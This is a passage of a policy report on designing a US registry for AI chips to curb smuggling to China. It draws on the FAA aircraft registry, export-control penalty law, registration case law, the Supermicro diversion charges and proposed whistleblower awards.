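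3. Reed's certificate ends when ownership passes to Jones, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Duration and return of Certificate* (14 CFR § 47.41). He has 21 days to note the sale on the back of the certificate and return it. Since the FAA's *Electronic Issuance of Aircraft Registration and Dealer Certificates* (2025), holders of electronic certificates can report the sale by email instead.
4. Reed must also file any notice that the Treasury requires within 15 days of the sale, unless the Treasury has exempted him (49 U.S.C. § 44109).
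5. The FAA records the bill of sale in a separate system for ownership documents, leases and loans, which the U.S. Code's *Recordation of conveyances, leases, and security instruments* (49 U.S.C. § 44107) requires it to keep.
6. The FAA issues Jones a certificate that lasts seven years.

A certificate also ends when the owner scraps the aircraft or registers it in another country.

Before it registers a used aircraft, the FAA checks earlier bills of sale for breaks in the chain of ownership. If Jones bought a plane, never filed her papers, and then sold it to Lee, the FAA would have no record that Jones had owned it. Lee therefore has a reason to ask for Jones's papers before paying. A chip registry could use the same check to detect an unreported sale when the next buyer tries to register the chip.

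### Why buyers file

Buyers need to register their aircraft because U.S. law generally prohibits flying an unregistered one (49 U.S.C. § 44101). Many insurance policies also exclude flights by unregistered aircraft, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

Buyers also have a reason to record the bill of sale. *Validity of conveyances, leases, and security instruments* (49 U.S.C. § 44108) makes an unrecorded sale valid only against the seller, the seller's heirs and anyone who actually knows about it. Suppose Jones buys a plane from Reed but doesn't file the bill of sale, and Reed then sells the plane again to Lee, who doesn't know about the first sale. If Lee files first, Jones can sue Reed, but she can't rely on her bill of sale against Lee. If Jones had filed before the second sale, her bill of sale would have been valid against everyone from the date she filed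 it.

The registration certificate doesn't provide this protection, because it isn't evidence in a dispute over who owns the aircraft (49 U.S.C. § 44103). But Jones sends the bill of sale with her application, so one filing gets her both permission to fly and a stronger claim to the plane.

### One third of the records in doubt

The FAA estimated around 2010 that roughly one third of its aircraft records were inaccurate despite these incentives. The incentives work on someone who has just bought a plane and wants to fly it. An owner who scraps a plane, leaves it in a barn or moves house gains little by telling the FAA, and the heirs of a dead owner may not know they should. Certificates also had no expiration date, so a wrong record could last indefinitely.

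The FAA's *Re-Registration and Renewal of Aircraft Registration* (2010) required owners to re-register their aircraft and then renew every three years. If an owner had died or scrapped the plane, nobody would renew, and the certificate would expire.

Congress later weakened this check. In 2018, it told the FAA to lengthen the registration period from three years to seven for private, noncommercial aircraft. Federal regulations (*Registration expiration and renewal*, 14 CFR § 47.40) now set seven years for certificates in general. The change saves paperwork but leaves wrong records in place for longer. If owners stop using their aircraft at random points in the period, an outdated record lasts an average of 1.5 years with three-year renewal and 3.5 years with seven-year renewal.

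Renewal is also poor at catching lies. GAO found that the FAA doesn't review individual owners' eligibility again when they certify that nothing has changed since they first registered, so a smuggler who lied on the first form can renew by confirming the same false information.

### Trusts, shell companies and false names

In 2020, GAO found that the FAA generally checked whether forms were complete and consistent, but accepted what applicants wrote about their identity, citizenship and address. In one case, an applicant registered an aircraft to a company whose two named members were a victim of identity theft and "John Doe". The registration stood for about a year, until investigators looking into aircraft operating abroad discovered the fraud.

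In another case, an aircraft broker forged signatures to register more than 20 aircraft in his own name, then used the certificates to support a $3 million bank loan. One of the real owners couldn't fly his plane for two years because the registry listed the broker as its owner. The same fraud could work on a chip registry if BIS changed the listed owner whenever a supposed buyer reported a purchase, so BIS should ask the previous owner to confirm the sale first.

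GAO also counted aircraft whose real owners were hard to identify from the registry:

| Form of ownership in 2018 | Aircraft | Share of registry |
|---|---|---|
| Limited liability companies | 54,549 | 18.5% |
| US companies using voting trusts | About 4,200 | 1.4% |
| Trusts for non-citizens | About 3,300 | 1.1% |
| Likely shell companies | About 2,300 | 0.8% |

The categories can overlap, and most of these owners may have ordinary business or tax reasons for the arrangement. GAO chose its fraud cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common fraud is.

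Trusts for non-citizens exist because US law generally doesn't let a foreigner who lives abroad register an aircraft directly. The foreigner can transfer legal title to a US trustee, often a bank or trust company, which registers the aircraft as its owner. Non-citizens can't hold more than 25 percent of the power to influence the trustee, but they can receive all the benefit of the aircraft. A voting trust does something similar for a company by giving a US citizen its foreign shareholders' votes.

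Both arrangements are legal, but they can put several layers between the FAA and the person who uses the aircraft. In one trust that GAO examined, the trustee was a bank and the company behind the trust was in the British Virgin Islands. Its mailing address was a post office box in Switzerland. Two directors of other intermediary companies had signed the papers illegibly without printing their names.

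The FAA had trouble learning from trustees how aircraft held in trust were operated and maintained. In 2013, it confirmed that trustees have the same duties as any other owner. The registry records owners rather than operators, so the FAA depends on the owner to know who is flying the aircraft. It expects certain owners to answer questions about the operator, crew and flights within five business days. This system fails when nobody can reach the owner. In one case, a foreign government seized a US-registered aircraft and flew it for almost a year until it crashed. The FAA had written to the owner several times, but the owner's registered agent refused the letters.

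### What the FAA has changed since 2020

The FAA agreed with all 15 of GAO's recommendations. By December 2025, it had carried out four of them and part of a fifth, according to GAO's list. Three of the four involved assessing the risk of fraud and writing a strategy to deal with it. For the fourth, the FAA put trust agreements and similar papers into searchable electronic files. Before that, investigators needed someone to look them up in Oklahoma City.

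The FAA also began using a new online system in December 2022. The system checks applicants' information through an outside service but keeps little of it. The law firm Vedder Price (2020) notes that Congress wanted a modern registry by October 2021, and that a 2019 inspector general's report had found outdated software, paper filing and a backlog. In December 2025, the FAA expected the new system to become the official record in early 2026, more than four years late.

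The FAA has made the least progress on identifying owners. A 1988 law required it to collect a driver's license number from individuals and a tax number from companies. The FAA proposed a rule in 1990 but withdrew it in 2005, partly because the records are public and adding personal data would have meant restricting access to them. In 2024, Congress ordered the FAA to act on 14 of the 15 recommendations by January 1, 2026 at the latest. A month before that date, the proposal to collect more identity data was still with the FAA's rulemaking office.

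Part of the problem is that the $5 registration fee raises far too little to pay for serious identity checks. With about 71,000 applications a year, it brings in roughly $355,000. The fee dates from 1964, and GAO calculated that it would have been $41 in 2019 if it had kept up with inflation.

### How far AI chips resemble aircraft

The aircraft registry relies on five conditions, and chips meet them only in part.

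**Number of items.** There are far more chips than aircraft. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers alone took more chips into China in 2024 and 2025 than there are aircraft on the US registry. But a single filing can cover a delivery of 800 chips, whereas people often buy aircraft one at a time. A chip registry would need a larger database than the FAA's, but not necessarily more staff to process filings.

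An aircraft displays its registration number on the outside, and anyone at an airport can look it up on the FAA's website. Criminals can paint on a false number, but they still have to fly and land where people can see it. A chip, by contrast, runs inside a locked building, and only someone who opens the server or has access to its software can see the chip's serial number.

The operator of an aircraft must show its registration certificate to any federal, state or local police officer who asks. BIS has only a few export control officers to check chips abroad, and they can't enter a foreign data center without permission. Police in Malaysia or Japan could enter the data centers there, but US law can't require them to check a US registry.

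The biggest weakness in the analogy is that aircraft buyers register mainly to get permission to fly, and chip buyers would have no similar reason to register. An unregistered aircraft can still fly, but its owner risks losing insurance cover and getting caught at the next airport. An unregistered H100 works as well as a registered one, and the operator of a data center in China would have no reason to ask for its certificate.

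The FAA can't register an aircraft that is on another country's register, and a US certificate ends when the owner registers the aircraft abroad. When an American sells a plane to a French buyer, the FAA can therefore close its record and leave the French authorities to keep track of the plane. No other country keeps a comparable register of AI chips. If BIS closed a chip's record when the chip left the United States, it would lose track of the chip just as the risk of smuggling began.

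The FAA mostly bars foreigners from registering aircraft, which is why some of them use trusts. A chip registry, by contrast, would have to include foreign holders, and letting any company register could remove one reason for using a front. But BIS would still restrict sales to companies headquartered in China, so those companies would still have a reason to use a front in Malaysia or Singapore.

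### What a chip registry could borrow

BIS could require periodic renewal, but it would need a much shorter period than the FAA's seven years. On the FAA's schedule, a chip that a large operator bought in January 2027 would first come up for renewal in 2034, probably after the operator had replaced it. Yearly renewal would fit better, and the owner could combine it with its annual chip count. To make false renewals harder, BIS should ask for a fresh list of serial numbers and check a random sample of the chips on site.

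Renewal would still be too slow to stop most smuggling. The Malaysian shell company kept its 2,400 H100s in a data center for only a few weeks, so the chips would have been gone for most of a year before the renewal was due. But renewal would help BIS find defunct companies and forgotten chips, and give it a reason to investigate an owner that stopped answering. BIS should keep an expired record open until someone explains what happened to the chips.

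A benefit tied to registration is harder to copy because BIS can't ground a chip. It could instead make future purchases depend on registration. A company that hadn't registered its existing chips or renewed their registration would need a license to buy more, even in a country where other buyers don't. This would matter to a cloud company that expects to order new chips every year, but not to a shell company set up for one purchase.

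BIS would have to answer quickly if companies needed its confirmation before they could buy or use chips. The FAA's registration backlog became such a problem that Congress ordered it in 2024 to process applications within 10 business days on average. Congress also let owners with pending renewal applications keep flying after their certificates expired. If servers lose 30 percent of their price in a year, as assumed earlier, leaving $30 million in servers idle for two weeks would cost the buyer about $350,000.

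Protection against rival claims would also be valuable for chips, especially to banks that lend against them. In June 2024, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged computing equipment to a company owned by Alibaba. If lenders had been required to record their claims with BIS to enforce them against other creditors, BIS would have learned about that link from a company with a financial reason to report it. But Malaysian law normally determines who has a claim on equipment in Malaysia, and Congress can't change that. The US government could offer this protection for chips inside the United States, where the risk of diversion is lower, but would need other governments' cooperation to extend it abroad.

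The easiest lesson to apply is to collect and check owners' identities from the start. Aircraft owners have grown used to a cheap public registry that requires little information, and the FAA has spent decades trying to add basic identity data. BIS has no registry to convert, and it would keep most of its records confidential, so the privacy concern that helped stop the FAA in 2005 would matter less. BIS could also charge a realistic fee. At the price in the Malaysian case, a $50 fee would add 0.1 percent to the cost of an H100 and raise $50 million for every million chips registered.

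## Penalties and what the reporter must have known

Because a chip registry would offer owners fewer benefits than the aircraft registry does, it would have to rely more on penalties. A fair penalty depends on what went wrong with a report and on what the company knew at the time.

US law has several standards of liability, and four matter here. Under no-fault liability, often called strict liability, the government doesn't have to prove what the company knew or intended. Negligence is a failure to take the care a reasonable company would. Knowledge means being aware of a fact or, in export law, deliberately avoiding learning it. Willfulness generally means knowing that the conduct is unlawful, though not necessarily knowing which rule it breaks.

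Suppose the reseller in the invented example has a month to report its private sale of 35 servers, which contain 280 chips. The table lists five ways this can go wrong and a sensible standard for each.

| Failure | What the reseller does | Mental state needed for a penalty | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late report | Reports two weeks after the deadline | None | Small fine that grows with the delay |
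| Missing report | Never reports the sale | None for a fine, willfulness for prosecution | Larger fine, or prosecution |
| Mistaken report | Lists 272 chips because a clerk skipped a server | Negligence | Correction, and a fine if the reseller was careless |
| Knowingly false report | Names a university that bought nothing | Knowledge for a heavy fine, willfulness for prosecution | Heavy fine, loss of export privileges or prison |
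| True report of an unlawful transfer | Accurately reports a sale that needed a license and had none | None for a fine over the sale, willfulness for prosecution | Reduced penalty for the sale, none for the report |

No-fault fines suit late reports because the filing date shows whether the company broke the rule. They suit mistakes less well, because the companies that report the most chips will make the most errors. If a large operator files 100,000 lines a year and gets one in a thousand wrong, it commits 100 violations. A grace period for corrections, like the five business days the NRC allows for radioactive sources, would spare the operator most of these violations.

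The last row is the hardest to get right. If BIS punished the reseller as severely as one that had hidden the sale, the reseller would have little reason to report it. But if BIS fully forgave any sale that was reported, a smuggler could ship the chips and then avoid punishment by filing a report.

### What export law already punishes

Most of these penalties already exist. The EAR make it a violation to fail to file a required report or to mislead BIS about a material fact, so BIS could punish both under a new reporting rule without new authority from Congress. The U.S. Senate version of the Chip Security Act has no penalty clause and would presumably rely on the same provisions.

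The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets the maximum penalties. For a civil violation, BIS can impose $374,474 (as adjusted for inflation in January 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS doesn't need to prove fault to impose a civil penalty. A federal appeals court accepted this in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), under an earlier export law, and BIS still works on that basis. A criminal conviction requires willfulness and can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Under a separate law, knowingly and willfully making a materially false statement to a federal agency can bring up to five years in prison.

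At $50,000 per chip, the private sale is worth $14 million, so the civil maximum is $28 million. The maximum for a relocation is less clear. No money changes hands when the reseller moves 30 servers to Japan, so if it doesn't report the move, its lawyers could argue that the transaction has no value and only the fixed sum applies. A chip rule should therefore require BIS to use the chips' market value.

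Knowledge matters mainly when a company helps with someone else's violation. The EAR define it to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true, which officials can infer from a person's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of facts. Suppose the reseller's customer claims to be a university, but an unrelated trading company pays and the delivery address is a freight warehouse. A manager who tells the staff not to ask questions has knowledge under this definition, but one who makes ordinary checks and believes a convincing forgery doesn't.

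The Senate bill's diversion report has a narrower trigger, "credible information", which a manager can avoid receiving by not asking. The final rule could close this gap by using the EAR's definition of knowledge instead.

Another part of the EAR comes close to a negligence standard. A company that has made a statement to BIS must correct it after receiving information from which a reasonably prudent person would know that a material fact has changed. If the reseller told BIS that the second Malaysian company was the user and later received an email indicating that the servers had moved to Shenzhen, it couldn't excuse its silence by saying nobody had understood the email.

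Companies can reduce a penalty by disclosing a violation before BIS learns of it. Under BIS's penalty guidelines, as revised in 2024, the starting point for a $14 million sale would be:

| | Company disclosed it | Company did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | Up to $7 million | Up to $14 million |
| Egregious case | Up to $14 million | Up to $28 million |

BIS then adjusts the figure for factors such as the company's compliance program. Deliberately not disclosing a significant violation counts against the company. The discount for voluntary disclosures could encourage companies to report unlawful transfers truthfully, but a report that the law requires might not qualify. A chip rule should state that required reports qualify.

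BIS can also take away export privileges. A denial order bars a company from taking part in exports of anything under the EAR and bars others from supplying it. The order can last up to 10 years after certain convictions. BIS can issue a renewable 180-day temporary order to prevent an imminent violation. BIS issued 29 denial orders in fiscal 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*.

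Fines are usually far smaller than the largest cases suggest. Mondaq reports that BIS completed 53 administrative cases in fiscal 2025 and imposed about $108 million in civil penalties. Cadence Design Systems alone accounted for $95 million, so the other 52 cases averaged about $250,000. In October 2026, Lambda Research, a software company, settled 66 alleged violations for $2 million, or about $30,000 each. The Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026) explains that the lack of written procedures, trained staff and timely legal advice increased Lambda's penalty. Carelessness can therefore make a fine larger, even though BIS doesn't have to prove carelessness to impose one.

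### Three Supreme Court cases on registration

The US Constitution limits how far a government can punish people for failing to register something. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to incriminate themselves, and due process requires that they have a fair chance to learn of a duty before they are punished for neglecting it. Three cases show how these limits could affect a chip registry.

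In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), prosecutors charged a man with possessing an unregistered short-barreled shotgun. The law exempted most people who had acquired such guns lawfully from registering them, so the duty fell mainly on people who had broken the rules. By registering, Haynes would have given the government evidence against himself. The Supreme Court ruled that the privilege against self-incrimination was a full defense.

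Congress rewrote the law the same year. The maker or seller now had to register the gun, and prosecutors could not use the registration as evidence of the registrant's earlier or simultaneous crimes. In *United States v. Freed* (1971), which concerned unregistered hand grenades, the Court upheld the new version. It also decided that prosecutors didn't have to prove the defendants knew the grenades were unregistered, since anyone would expect the law to restrict grenades.

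In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court considered a Los Angeles ordinance that required people with felony convictions to register with the police if they stayed for more than five days. Lambert had lived there for over seven years and had never heard of the duty. The Court overturned her conviction by five votes to four, because she had done nothing except live in the city and her situation gave her no reason to ask about registration.

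A chip registry should mostly avoid the problem in *Haynes*, because most owners acquired their chips lawfully and have no crime to reveal. The risk is greatest in the opening inventory, when an individual with smuggled chips would have to declare them or break the new rule. Congress could bar prosecutors, as it did in 1968, from using an individual's declaration as evidence of an earlier offense. Prosecutors could still bring a case with other evidence.

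Companies wouldn't need this protection because they have no privilege against self-incrimination. The Court treats the privilege as personal, and a company is a separate legal entity that acts through its employees. Regulators would also struggle to supervise companies that could withhold any incriminating record. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court applied this rule even to a man who owned and ran two small companies. He had to hand over their records, but prosecutors could not tell a jury that he personally had produced them.

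If the Malaysian company that shipped 2,400 H100s to China had been subject to a reporting rule, it could not have cited the Constitution as a reason not to report. Its director could have refused to answer questions about his own part, but the company would have had to find someone else to file. A person who bought a used server in his own name would have a better claim to remain silent, but he still could not lie. In *United States v. Knox* (1969), the Supreme Court allowed the prosecution of a gambler who had filed a false tax form, even though a truthful one might have incriminated him.

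*Lambert* is unlikely to protect a cloud company that buys thousands of servers, because a company in that business should expect export rules to apply. Courts have also read the case narrowly. But a used graphics card is much more ordinary than a grenade, and a small laboratory that buys one might not know that it must report anything. BIS could address this by requiring sellers to give each buyer a written notice. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* finds that government training and outreach on export controls have slowed while penalties have risen, which is the wrong combination for a rule that would reach many new companies.

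### What false records allegedly hid in the Supermicro case

The Supermicro prosecution is a useful test of a reporting rule because the alleged scheme depended on false records. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the server maker; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker and contractor.

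Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges and Chang has not appeared in court. The allegations against both remain unproven. Supermicro is not a defendant.

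Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang had a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. A logistics company allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went there in about three weeks of spring 2025.

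The manufacturer's compliance staff noticed problems. As the orders grew, they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to the indictment as summarized in Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted, and Chang allegedly arranged for a friendly auditor.

Each of the allegedly false records answered a question that a suspicious official might ask. Someone outside the scheme could have checked each one:

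| Record | What it allegedly showed | Possible outside check |
|---|---|---|
| End-user documents | Company-1 would use the servers itself | Ask for its customers and power bills |
| Leases | It had enough data-center space | Ask the landlord |
| Stock in the warehouse | The servers were still there | Switch on a random sample |
| Statements to a Commerce Department officer | The servers were in storage | Compare them with carriers' records |

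The third check would have been especially effective because the replicas didn't work. The conspirators allegedly showed some of the same replicas to the manufacturer in August 2025 and prepared them again for a Commerce Department inspection that December.

If the allegations are true, a transfer reporting rule would not have stopped the first sale, because the seller's and buyer's reports would both have been accurate, as with the Malaysian shell company. To hide the later shipments to China, Company-1 would have had to leave them unreported and file a year-end inventory listing servers it no longer had.

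That false inventory would have made prosecution easier. To prove an illegal export, prosecutors have to show where the servers went, which is hard once they are in China. If a rule required yearly inventories, prosecutors could instead charge a smuggler over a false one, and would need to show only that the servers weren't at the declared address on the declared date and that the person who signed knew it.

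The case also raises the question of whose knowledge counts as the company's. US law can hold a company responsible for a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and partly for the company's benefit. According to Nonpro Archive, Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, has argued that the company was deceived. A chip rule could reduce this problem by requiring a named compliance officer, whose pay does not depend on sales, to sign each report. If executives overruled that officer, the company would find it harder to deny that it knew.

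### When a violation pays

For someone who cares only about money, a violation pays when

gain > chance of a penalty × size of the penalty.

"Chance" here means the probability that BIS detects the violation, proves it and collects. The penalty is what the violator actually loses, including any profit the government takes back.

Suppose a company can profit $8 million by diverting the 800 chips in the invented lot, worth $40 million. The maximum civil fine is twice the chips' value, or $80 million, so the break-even chance of being fined is 8/80, or 10 percent. All the figures in the table are assumptions for illustration, except the legal maximum.

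| Violator | Chance of a penalty | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Does diversion pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller that can pay the maximum fine | 5% | $80 million | $4 million | Yes |
| The same reseller, with better enforcement | 15% | $80 million | $12 million | No |
| Shell company with $1 million in assets | 50% | $1 million | $0.5 million | Yes |
| Cloud company that would lose $500 million in future profit under a denial order | 5% | $500 million | $25 million | No |

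The third row shows why larger fines alone won't deter a shell company. It would lose at most $1 million, so it would have $7 million left even if it were certain to be caught. BIS could require unfamiliar buyers to pay a deposit, but few honest start-ups could afford one large enough to deter a shell company. At a 50 percent chance of a penalty, the shell company would need to have at least $16 million at risk, or 40 percent of the price of the chips.

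Prison may be the only serious threat to the people behind a shell company, since a company can't serve a sentence for its employees. Liaw, Chang and Sun each faced up to 30 years on the three original counts. The threat is weaker when the organizers live abroad.

The same calculation supports small fines for late reports. If a report costs $200 in staff time and BIS detects half of missing reports, a $1,000 fine makes the expected loss from not filing $500. Threatening an honest company with millions of dollars in fines over a forgotten spreadsheet would be excessive, and the company might hide the mistake instead of correcting it.

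BIS has the most room to improve in detection. Mondaq reports that it carried out 1,786 checks after delivery in fiscal 2025, but these covered every kind of controlled item, not just chips. Epoch AI assumes a 25 percent discovery rate for diverted chips, which is a rough upper limit on the chance of a penalty because many of those discoveries have not led to one.

### Paying insiders to report

Insiders could raise the chance of detection because a large diversion needs many people's help. Suppose that ten people know about one and that each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is

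1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent.

If BIS then penalized the company in a third of such cases, the overall chance of a penalty would be about 13 percent, just above the reseller's break-even point. In reality the chances aren't independent, because conspirators choose people they trust and share the profits with them.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed on May 20, 2026, would pay insiders to report violations. Under the text in the Congressional Record, a whistleblower whose original information leads to a fine could receive between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected. Foreign citizens would qualify, but people on the Entity List would not. Whistleblowers could report anonymously, although BIS could ask for their names before paying an award.

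The bill would give BIS 60 days to decide whether a tip is credible and, if so, to open an investigation. Under the passed text, BIS would then update the whistleblower at least every 90 days, although *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) gives the interval as 30 days. Fines from whistleblower cases would pay for the program.

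An award would be $8 million to $24 million on the maximum fine of $80 million, and $200,000 to $600,000 on a fine the size of Lambda's. But the award depends on how much of the fine BIS collects. If a shell company could pay only $1 million, the whistleblower would get $100,000 to $300,000, even if BIS recovered all $40 million worth of chips. The bill mentions rewarding tips that lead to forfeited property, but its formula counts only fines. Congress could fix this by including the value of seized chips. The bill also says that BIS "may" pay an award, so an insider who risks a career might receive nothing.

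Compliance and audit staff are among the people most likely to notice a false report, but they generally can't receive an award for what they learn through their work. They can qualify if they have a reasonable basis to believe that the company is obstructing an investigation or that disclosure is necessary to prevent significant financial harm, or if 120 days have passed since they raised the matter internally. The wait gives companies time to correct their own mistakes, but smugglers can move many servers in that time. A shorter wait for suspected diversion, perhaps 10 days, would be more useful.

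The bill doesn't expressly exclude people who took part in the violation from receiving an award. Smugglers often have the best evidence, and an award wouldn't protect them from prosecution, though paying them seems distasteful. The Justice Department's new program for tips about fraud in health care and other government programs generally excludes people who took part in the fraud, according to The National Law Review's *DOJ Raises the Stakes*. The program pays $10,000 to $30,000 soon after prosecutors file charges, instead of making people wait for a fine. An export program could combine a small early payment with a later percentage of the fine.

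Awards could also attract false or speculative tips. The bill would require anyone seeking an award to submit their information under penalty of perjury, and BIS could bar people who repeatedly sent tips that weren't credible. Employees who knowingly filed false reports would lose the bill's protection against retaliation. Other employees fired for reporting could sue for reinstatement and twice their lost pay.

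A registry would make tips easier to check. If an employee claimed that 280 chips had left a warehouse, BIS could look up whether the company still listed them there and send an inspector with the serial numbers. Without a registry, BIS would first have to find out what the company was supposed to have.

The whistleblower bill was not yet law in early December 2026. FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* shows that a House committee approved a companion bill by 43 votes to 1 in April, but it lists no vote on the House floor. The whistleblower bill is also not among the three chip measures that The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) lists in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new Congress begins on January 3, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

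## Reaching owners outside the United States

Fines, prison sentences and rewards for insiders affect a foreign owner only if US law applies to its chips and US officials can act on a violation. The law already covers many sales between foreign companies, but enforcing it is harder, especially when the owner no longer needs anything from an American company.

### How US rules follow a chip

US export rules apply to the item, whereas most laws apply to people in a country or to its citizens abroad. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover US-origin goods "wherever located", whoever owns them. They also cover a foreign-made product if controlled US parts make up more than 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent for a few embargoed destinations.

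A chip made entirely in Taiwan might fall outside both rules, so the US government relies on the foreign direct product rule. For AI chips, this rule has a product test and a destination test.

To pass the product test, a chip must have a listed classification, such as 3A090. Its maker must also have produced it directly with certain US technology or software, or in a plant where a major piece of equipment was made with such technology. Advanced chip factories everywhere use American equipment and design software, so their AI chips pass. A chip meets the destination test if someone knows that it is going to "any location worldwide", which excludes almost nothing.

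Suppose a Taiwanese factory makes an Nvidia chip, and a local server maker installs it and sells the server to a reseller in Malaysia. The reseller then sells it to a company in Thailand. The server has never been in the United States, and neither the reseller nor the buyer is American. But under the EAR the shipment to Thailand is a reexport, and since November 19, 2026, the reseller has generally needed a US license for it. If the buyer were in Japan, the EAR would still cover the server but wouldn't require a license. BIS could require a report of the sale in either case, because it can regulate an item without requiring a license.

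This claim is weak where it relies on the word "worldwide", which seems to come from the AI Diffusion Rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reported that formal notice of the rule's rescission would follow shortly, but the wording was still in the regulations in April 2026. An owner in Japan could argue that BIS no longer meant to apply it, so a reporting rule should itself state that it applies worldwide.

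### Does reporting need a "drastic expansion"?

Convergence Analysis argued in 2024 that requiring two foreign companies to report a deal between themselves had no precedent, would require expanding the foreign direct product rule and would alarm US allies. The group also expected the requirement to widen the gap between organizations aligned with the United States and those aligned with China.

This argument combines the question of which chips US law covers with that of what their owners must do. The foreign direct product rule determines only which chips are covered. As worded in April 2026, it already covers controlled chips anywhere, so BIS would need to create a new duty for owners but would not need to widen the rule.

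BIS already asks some foreign companies for information, so the claim that there is no precedent is also too strong. A foreign reexporter that applies for a US license has to tell BIS about a deal with another foreign company. Since 2016, the EAR have also treated some changes in the ownership of a spacecraft as reexports, even when both parties are outside the United States and the spacecraft doesn't move. Companies must send BIS a one-time report before they can use one exemption for foreign technology that contains US technology. These duties cover far fewer transactions than a chip registry would.

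The record-keeping power in the U.S. House of Representatives' June 2026 amendment is a better test because it was written for chips. The amendment doesn't restrict the Commerce Department to demanding data from Americans, and it doesn't mention the foreign direct product rule. Breaking the new requirements would violate the Export Control Reform Act, so its existing penalties would apply.

But the amendment borrows that act's definitions of export, reexport and in-country transfer, which apply only to items under US export controls. Coverage of many Taiwanese-made chips would therefore still depend on the foreign direct product rule. A Malaysian investor that bought servers locally and left the same user in place could also argue that the department had no power to ask about the sale, since such a sale isn't an in-country transfer.

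The Export Control Reform Act already authorizes the department to require information from people outside the United States. The amendment would make that power more specific and give it a clear purpose. Convergence Analysis therefore seems to have overstated the legal change needed. This doesn't affect its prediction of foreign resistance or its doubt that BIS could enforce the duty without more money.

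### The levers and a fourth owner

In the earlier example, a server passed from a reseller through companies A and B to C, the fourth owner, and neither B nor C reported B's sale to C. Suppose C is a small Thai company with local customers. It has no money or staff in the United States and doesn't plan to buy another controlled chip.

| Lever | What it can do | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|
| License conditions | Take away an approval if its holder breaks the terms | None, unless C has a license |
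| Contract terms | Let a seller sue its customer | Small, and only B has a contract with C |
| Refusal of chips and support | Stop new purchases, repairs and updates | Almost none |
| Entity List | Cut off most US-controlled goods | Almost none |
| Ban on dealing in unlawfully transferred chips | Keep informed buyers and repair shops away | Some, if C wants to sell or repair its chips |
| US prosecution | Fine the company or imprison its managers | Small, unless they travel or Thailand helps |
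| Agreement with Thailand | Let Thai officials inspect C and fine it | Large |

License conditions are strongest before delivery. Under BIS's January 2026 policy on sales to China, exporters must make several certifications and identify their customers' remote users in certain countries of concern, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Exporters and Chinese recipients must also provide plans for customer checks and physical security. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the US think tank IAPS, argues that BIS has "almost zero leverage" once the chips are in China. BIS may have slightly more leverage than that over a recipient that wants more chips, but the claim describes C's position well.

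Contracts can carry a reporting duty further down the chain if every seller makes its buyer accept the same terms. The EAR, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, already include a model certificate that a supplier can use to warn its customer that an item may be subject to US rules. A certificate for chips could also explain how to report a resale. But if each company has a 90 percent chance of passing the terms on, the chance that they reach C after the three sales from the reseller is only 73 percent (0.9³). At 80 percent per company, it is about 51 percent. Even if the terms reach C, the manufacturer has no contract with C and may be unable to sue.

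Large buyers are easier to bind. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to verify where its chips were, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Unlike C, a company that expects to order Nvidia's next chips has a reason to agree.

The Entity List has the same limitation, because it stops future supplies but doesn't recover chips a company already has. Listing a company can also take a long time. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but didn't list it until November 2026. Lau and colleagues, citing *The New York Times*, write that the department handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers had contacted its investigators. The department says it followed proper procedure.

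General Prohibition 10 of the EAR could affect C indirectly. It bars people from using, buying, selling or servicing an item if they know that it has been involved in an export violation. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) points out that this can expose service providers as well as users to US penalties. If B's failure to report the sale were a violation, a repair company that knew about it could not legally service C's servers. A searchable list of chips with missing reports would make it harder for such companies to claim they didn't know, and would give C a reason to demand proof of reporting from B before paying. But this would probably not change C's behavior if C ran its servers itself until they failed.

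Prosecution requires evidence and a defendant who can be arrested. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes charges in November 2025 over chips allegedly sent to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggling had rarely led to civil or criminal penalties. Most extradition treaties also require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. Smuggling by fraud often meets that requirement, but failing to file a form with BIS probably isn't a crime in Thailand.

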